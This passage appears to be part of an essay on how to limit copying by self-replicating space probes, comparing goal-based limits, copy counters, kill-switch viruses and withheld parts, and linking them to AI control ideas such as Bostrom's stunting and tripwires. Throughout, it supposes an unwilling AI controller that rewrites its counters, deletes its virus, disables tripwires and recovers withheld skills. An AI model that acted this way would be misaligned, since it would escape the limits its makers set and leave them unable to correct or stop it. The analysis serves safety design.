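Siddiqui and colleagues also distinguish between suppressing a capability, which leaves it hidden in the model, and removing it. By that standard, goals and hardware checks only suppress replication, while withholding tries to remove the ability. Withholding is usually harder to get past than a hardware check, because the controller has to build something, such as a chip factory, rather than disable something, such as a counter whose wires it can cut.

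A probe's controller could probably redesign a missing bracket in an afternoon, but it might never decrypt a file of plans if the makers kept the key at home. Even so, encrypting the plans protects the makers no better than leaving them off the probe, because a controller that could work out the plans itself wouldn't need the file.

### A counter modelled on chromosomes

In 2022 Ellery proposed a copy counter modelled on telomeres, the protective caps at the ends of chromosomes. A human cell loses 50 to 200 letters of DNA from its telomeres each time it divides, and it stops dividing when they become too short, after around 50 divisions.

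Ellery's machine would keep its instructions in magnetic core memory. The memory has a tail of blank cells, one for each generation that the makers allow. Each round of copying has four steps:

1. The parent physically removes one cell from its tail.
2. A second counter sets how many offspring the parent will build in this round, normally two.
3. The parent builds a blank memory for each offspring, with a tail as short as its own has become.
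4. The parent copies its instructions into the new memories.

Ellery considers removing a cell more robust than lowering a number stored in software. Parent and offspring always have tails of the same length, so the whole population runs out of cells at the same time.

The number of machines depends on both the length of the tail and how many offspring each parent has. Freitas and Merkle describe studies from 1980 in which each machine makes a fixed number of copies and then stops for good. The table compares that rule with Ellery's.

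| Rule | Machines after 13 generations | Machines after 24 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Every machine builds two per generation (Ellery) | 1,594,323 | 282 billion |
| Every machine builds two in its lifetime, then stops | 16,383 | 34 million |
| Every machine builds one per generation | 8,192 | 17 million |

Ellery would allow 24 generations for colonizing the Galaxy, which he calculates would produce 424 billion machines across all generations. A generation limit that sounds strict can therefore allow several machines for every star.

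Ellery considers the counter reliable if each parent builds one offspring per round. Building two requires the second counter, perhaps a toggle switch, which can fail. If it never registers that the second offspring is finished, the parent keeps building without returning to step 1, and its tail stops getting shorter. The tail would still limit the number of generations, but a parent could have any number of offspring. Ellery compares this to cancer and concludes that counters are vulnerable to runaway copying and need backup safeguards.

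He reached this conclusion by analysing the design and comparing it with biology, without building or simulating a counter. Makers could avoid this fault by allowing only one offspring per round. Reaching 1.5 million machines would then take 20 or 21 rounds instead of 13, which hardly matters if the aim is to limit copying.

Sabotage is harder to prevent than malfunction. Between 85 and 90 percent of human tumours produce telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds telomeres. Most of the others copy DNA from one telomere to another, and tumours can switch to this second method when treatment blocks the first. Tumours get round the telomere counter through random mutation, but a controller could do it on purpose. It builds the memory for its offspring, so if it can make a tail of 12 cells, it could also make one of 1,000.

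The makers could prevent this by using cells that the probe can't manufacture, but then the counter would be an imported part, and the limit would depend on withholding. They would also have to stop the controller from building a memory without a tail. Freitas and Merkle's advice to spread the controls across the whole machine would help against a copying error, but a controller that understood the design could still redesign the copy to work without them.

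Ellery's last safeguard is a computer virus, stored in the probe's memory, that activates if a parent starts a third offspring in one round. It could set the weights of every stored neural circuit to zero, so the printer would produce circuits with their connections cut. But metal whiskers might grow across the gaps and reconnect them. Ellery therefore considers replacing the weights with those of a network that is trained only to output its own weights and so would be bad at everything else.

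The virus needs its own way to count offspring. If it relies on the toggle switch, the same fault that starts runaway replication also prevents the virus from detecting it. A controller that can read and edit its memory could also find the virus and delete it.

### Four controllers and a random fault

Wiley suggests that the two sides in the dispute over self-replicating probes had different machines in mind. Sagan and Newman's fears fit a probe not much more sophisticated than today's, while Tipler's supporters imagine a brilliant one. The probe's goals matter as well as its intelligence, because a brilliant probe may or may not want to keep the limit. In the table, a "strong" controller could eventually rework the probe's hardware and recover missing skills, while a "weak" controller could do neither within its mission.

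| Case | Goal-based limit | Hardware check | Withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak and willing | Holds, apart from mistakes | Catches mistakes | Catches mistakes |
| Weak and unwilling | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Strong and willing | Holds while the goals last | Adds little | Adds a delay if the goals change |
| Strong and unwilling | Fails | Probably fails | Delays copying |
| Random fault | May fail | May catch the fault or fail itself | Holds |

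A weak, willing controller might lose count of its copies or misread an instruction. Either a counter or a missing part would catch that kind of mistake, but the counter is probably better because it doesn't interfere with repairs.

Withholding is most reliable with a weak, unwilling controller. But real controllers will vary in ability, and some might be able to bypass a counter but not grow a silicon crystal. Withholding works on these controllers even though a hardware check doesn't. This is the best reason to choose withholding over a lock or a counter, although no one knows how wide the range of such controllers is.

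If the controller is capable and willing to limit its copying, its goal provides nearly all the protection against unwanted copying. The controller might even repair a broken copy counter. But it might also learn to make chips for a good reason, such as finishing the mission after its spares ran low halfway through. From then on, only its goals and any hardware checks would prevent copying. The makers could forbid it to learn chipmaking, but the skill would then stay missing only because the controller obeyed.

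Random faults are the easiest case. Ellery and Eiben note that when a machine copies its instructions, a linear increase in error-correction resources reduces the error rate exponentially. They also suggest designing the instructions so that any mutation produces a machine that doesn't work. Tipler similarly describes a mutated copy that never starts up, and Wiley thinks a simple checksum might be enough to ensure this. A checksum is a number calculated from the stored instructions that almost always changes if they do.

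These measures protect stored information, which may include the controller's goals, but a worn switch can still fail. Withholding replication know-how protects against both corrupted information and failed hardware, since neither fault is likely to give the probe the knowledge it lacks.

If a fault did start a runaway, distance would slow it down. Freitas and Merkle explain that a population of probes can't spread faster than its ships travel. Once travel speed limits growth, the number of probes grows with the cube of time instead of exponentially. The runaway would take longer to reach distant stars, but this wouldn't help the planetary system where it began.

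### Does withholding fail where it is most needed?

The strong, unwilling controller is the case that would worry the makers most, and it leads to the main objection to withholding:

- An ambitious mission needs a controller with general engineering ability.
- A controller with that ability, a working probe to study and enough time can recover whatever its makers withheld.
- Withholding therefore fails with the most capable controllers, which are the ones that most need a limit.

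The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a similar dilemma in *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book about AI systems far more intelligent than people. According to IEET, the website of a think tank on emerging technologies, he divides methods of control into those that shape an AI's motives and those that limit its capabilities. One way to limit capabilities is "stunting", which includes running the AI on slow hardware, giving it little memory, or restricting its data. Bostrom thinks it would be hard to find the right amount of stunting, because too much would leave an ordinary, unintelligent program and too little would leave an AI that could overcome its limits.

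He is also doubtful about restricting an AI to data from one narrow field, such as peptide chemistry, because the data might imply facts about other subjects and the AI might work out a great deal by reasoning alone. According to *The Central Argument Map*, a diagram of the book's reasoning, he concludes that only shaping an AI's motives has a chance of preventing a disastrous takeover.

*Superintelligence 13*, the notes and comments of an online group that read the book, suggests that limits on capability only delay a superintelligence until someone less careful builds an unrestricted one. It adds that this may be too pessimistic, because a restricted AI could still be useful or could help people reach a more stable situation. Delay is also more valuable for a probe than for an AI on Earth, because the mission may end before the controller succeeds, and a rival is much less likely to turn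 up with an unrestricted controller.

Some commenters discuss whether an AI with many separate skills would be easier or harder to stunt. One proposes limiting it skill by skill and lists forbidden subjects, including computers, chip design and programming languages. Another doubts this would work for programming, because understanding structure may be part of general intelligence. A third describes someone who had lost some abilities to a stroke but found a way to dial a phone within two minutes.

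The stroke example is only an anecdote, but it illustrates how remaining abilities can make up for a missing one. The list of forbidden subjects also has a practical problem, because it relies on a monitor to detect and interrupt the AI's forbidden thoughts. On a probe, that monitor would be another hardware check that the controller would have to keep working.

Mckernon and Shovelain give a different reply in *Information theoretic boxing of superintelligences*. They argue that if an action requires a certain amount of information about the outside world, an AI with less than that amount can't carry it out, however intelligent it is. Critics of this kind of limit point out that a short password can unlock a long message, so a little information can be very useful. Mckernon and Shovelain answer that a password is only useful to an AI that can then read the message.

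Their argument is reasonable for an AI in a sealed box, but a probe has to gather information to do its job. At a million bits per second, its instruments would collect enough data to fill one of Freitas's memory caches in less than four months. Most of that data would have nothing to do with manufacturing, but the controller could choose what to measure. The makers therefore have much less influence over what the controller learns after launch than over what it knows at launch.

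### Testing the two premises

The objection's first premise is not true of every mission. A probe that flies past a star and sends home pictures of its planets needs to navigate, diagnose faults and replace broken modules, but it doesn't need a mine or a furnace. An explorer built by a separate factory doesn't need them either.

In these cases, the limit comes mainly from the lack of a workshop, so the makers gain little by also hiding knowledge from the controller. The premise is much more convincing for the factory itself, which has to work with unfamiliar ores and recover from unforeseen breakdowns. Its makers can't list in advance the skills it will need, so they would be tempted to give it a controller that can learn almost anything.

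The second premise leaves out equipment, which the engineers who copied the B-29 could get from the rest of Soviet industry. If a probe lacked a part that takes a large industry to make, its controller might be unable to replicate the probe even after working out the theory.

Such parts may eventually come within reach. Freitas's factory takes 267 years before it can build chip-makers, even with full plans and a controller that is supposed to replicate, so an unwilling controller with no plans would presumably take longer. But if it has a growing factory and no deadline, the lack of equipment may only add to the delay.

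The makers can sometimes impose a deadline by withholding chip-making, because the controller can then search for the missing skill only while its own chips last. Suppose recovering the skill would take 1,000 years on average, with the same chance of success every year. A controller with enough spares for 200 years would have about an 18 percent chance of succeeding in time, rising to about 63 percent with enough for 1,000 years. Longer missions are therefore harder to limit, because the extra spares give the controller both more time to search and more parts for building copies. The controller could also stretch its supply by running on fewer computers.

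The objection is convincing when makers withhold only knowledge and the probe has a large workshop and centuries to spare. It is weaker when they withhold equipment and the mission is short. It also doesn't show that goals or hardware checks would do better. An unwilling controller has already abandoned its goal of restraint, and a controller that can build a chip factory from scratch can probably remove a counter. Even if withholding delays replication by only a century, the other limits may not delay it at all.

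### Limits that fail together

Since each limit has different weaknesses, the makers could combine them. Ellery and Eiben do this for their lunar replicator and compare it to the defence of warships, where an attacker must get past fighter aircraft, two ranges of missile and close-in guns. Their main safeguards are error correction and the cut-offs for salt and metals. They add fixed weights and radios that can receive but not transmit.

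They also consider the most drastic option, letting only one central factory build machines. This would eliminate most of the productivity that makes self-replication attractive. If the factory built two machines per generation, there would be 27 machines after thirteen generations, including the factory. If every machine built two, there would be about 1.6 million, or 59,000 times as many. Ellery and Eiben reject the option as impractical for this reason. Their other safeguards reduce productivity less because they let the machines multiply until something goes wrong.

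At another star, a strong, unwilling controller could defeat nearly all of these safeguards. Error correction would accurately copy any instructions the controller had rewritten. The controller could also build a transmitter, run the central mine and factory itself, and keep notes to get around the fixed weights. Ellery and Eiben planned the scheme for simple machines on the Moon with people nearby, so this isn't a fault in the scheme for its original purpose.

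Suppose a probe has a goal of restraint, a copy counter and a missing part, and each safeguard fails 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in 0.1 percent of cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

If there is also a 5 percent chance of a single cause that defeats all three limits at once, the chance that they all fail rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1 percent, which is about 51 times as high as before. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A fourth limit that also fails 10 percent of the time, and that the same cause defeats, would only reduce the total to about 5.0 percent. Halving the chance of the shared cause would reduce it to about 2.6 percent.

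A capable, unwilling controller is a common cause of this kind. It won't follow the goal, and it can get around the counter and, given time, the missing part. The makers would therefore gain more from reducing the chance of sending such a controller than from adding another counter.

Tests could easily miss this problem. As an invented example, suppose a counter fails 10 percent of the time when the probe's controller leaves it alone, but 90 percent of the time when the controller tries to defeat it. Suppose also that the goal fails 10 percent of the time, and that the controller then tries to defeat the counter and has a 50 percent chance of replacing the missing part. The chance that all three limits fail is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 4.5 percent. Makers who tested the counter only with cooperative controllers would expect 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.5 percent.

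Siddiqui and colleagues also recommend layered safeguards for AI models. Developers would control the training data, alter the trained model, and use guardrails to check the finished system's inputs and outputs. On Earth, a company can run those guardrails on computers that the model doesn't control. But a probe's controller maintains every computer on board, so a guardrail there is less independent of the controller it is meant to restrain.

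Limits can also fail together without the controller intending it. If the controller's goals, the counter's program and the list of permitted designs are all stored in one memory, damage to that memory could affect all three. The makers can avoid this by storing them separately or by choosing limits that work in different ways. Combining a goal of restraint with a missing part works better than using two counters, because a memory fault that corrupts the goal can't supply the part.

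One limit can also protect another. Bostrom proposes "tripwires", which would shut an AI down if tests showed that it had developed a new ability. A probe could have an automatic tripwire that cut the power to a furnace if the furnace began growing silicon crystals. The controller might disable the tripwire, but it would have to do so before it could experiment with crystals.

On the Moon, a tripwire could alert people, who would have years to respond if the probe's controller needed years to recover the missing skill. At another star, no one could respond in time unless recovering the skill took very long. If no one could respond, withholding the skill would prevent copying only if the probe wore out before its controller recovered it.
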